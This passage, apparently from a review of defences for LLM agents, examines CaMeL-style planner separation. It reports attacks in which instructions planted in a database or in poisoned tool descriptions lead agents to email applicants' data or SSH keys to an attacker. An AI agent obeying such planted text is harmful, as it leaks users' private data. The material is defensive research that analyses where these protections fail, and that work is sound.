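These designs also need more computation. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add reminders, because its planner must write long programs. CaMeL also checks its policies while the program runs, so it may make many model calls before it refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it starts and return any violation to the planner for correction. Their method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

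### Text that passes from one agent to another

The separation can fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database could not affect the agent that read the database or the one that coordinated the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

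The remedy is to send the instruction and the data through separate channels. The receiving planner reads "send the summary to Julie", while the summary itself stays in a variable. Software checks that nothing derived from a tool's result gets into the instruction. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. In the industrial test, separating the channels lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

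Most of this improvement came from older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without any of these defences, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 percent. The attacks were fixed, so the result does not show how either model would do against an adaptive attacker, which is when the structural protection matters most.

### When the planner reads the attacker's text

CaMeL keeps tool results away from the planner, but the planner has to read the tools' descriptions to know what they do and write a program. Peters-Gill and colleagues include tool descriptions in the trusted information that may determine the plan, and Costa and colleagues also assume that descriptions are trustworthy. A poisoned description therefore reaches the planner, which the design is supposed to protect.

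With the poisoned calculator connected, the planner might write a program that reads the user's SSH key and passes it to `add`. The interpreter would accept the plan as legitimate, but the labels could still prevent the theft if they mark the key as readable only by the user and the policy treats the calculator's publisher as an outsider. This protection would not exist by default, because someone has to write a policy for each connected server.

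Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack would be harder to stop, because the tool description contained the attacker's phone number. The planner could copy the number into its program, and Nikolaou and colleagues count values written directly in the program as trusted. A rule that blocks untrusted recipients would then accept the number. The check on who may read the data might still block stolen chats, but it might allow a message the user had just dictated, since FIDES treats the user's own requests as public unless somebody chooses another label.

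AgentDojo puts its attacks in tool results, so the low attack rates above do not apply to poisoned descriptions. These designs can protect against a malicious publisher only if the host or an administrator first vets everything about a tool that the planner will read, and pins the approved version. With CaMeL, there can be more text to vet than usual. Its planner writes code to process results it has never read, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's results to that tool's description.

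The permissions need vetting too. Jiang and colleagues warn that a malicious server can defeat ChainCaps by declaring an overly generous manifest, so the publisher should not write it. Generating permissions automatically from the publisher's description has the same weakness. Yan built a classifier that did this, and a rule forbidding a type of action failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered. Yan tested only ordinary tools, not ones with deliberately misleading descriptions.

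Reading the descriptions carefully may not be enough. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) found that people could not distinguish its optimised malicious descriptions from harmless ones. An organisation could instead write its own short description of each approved tool and give the planner only that. The publisher could then exert influence only through the tool's code and results, and CaMeL would treat the results as untrusted data.
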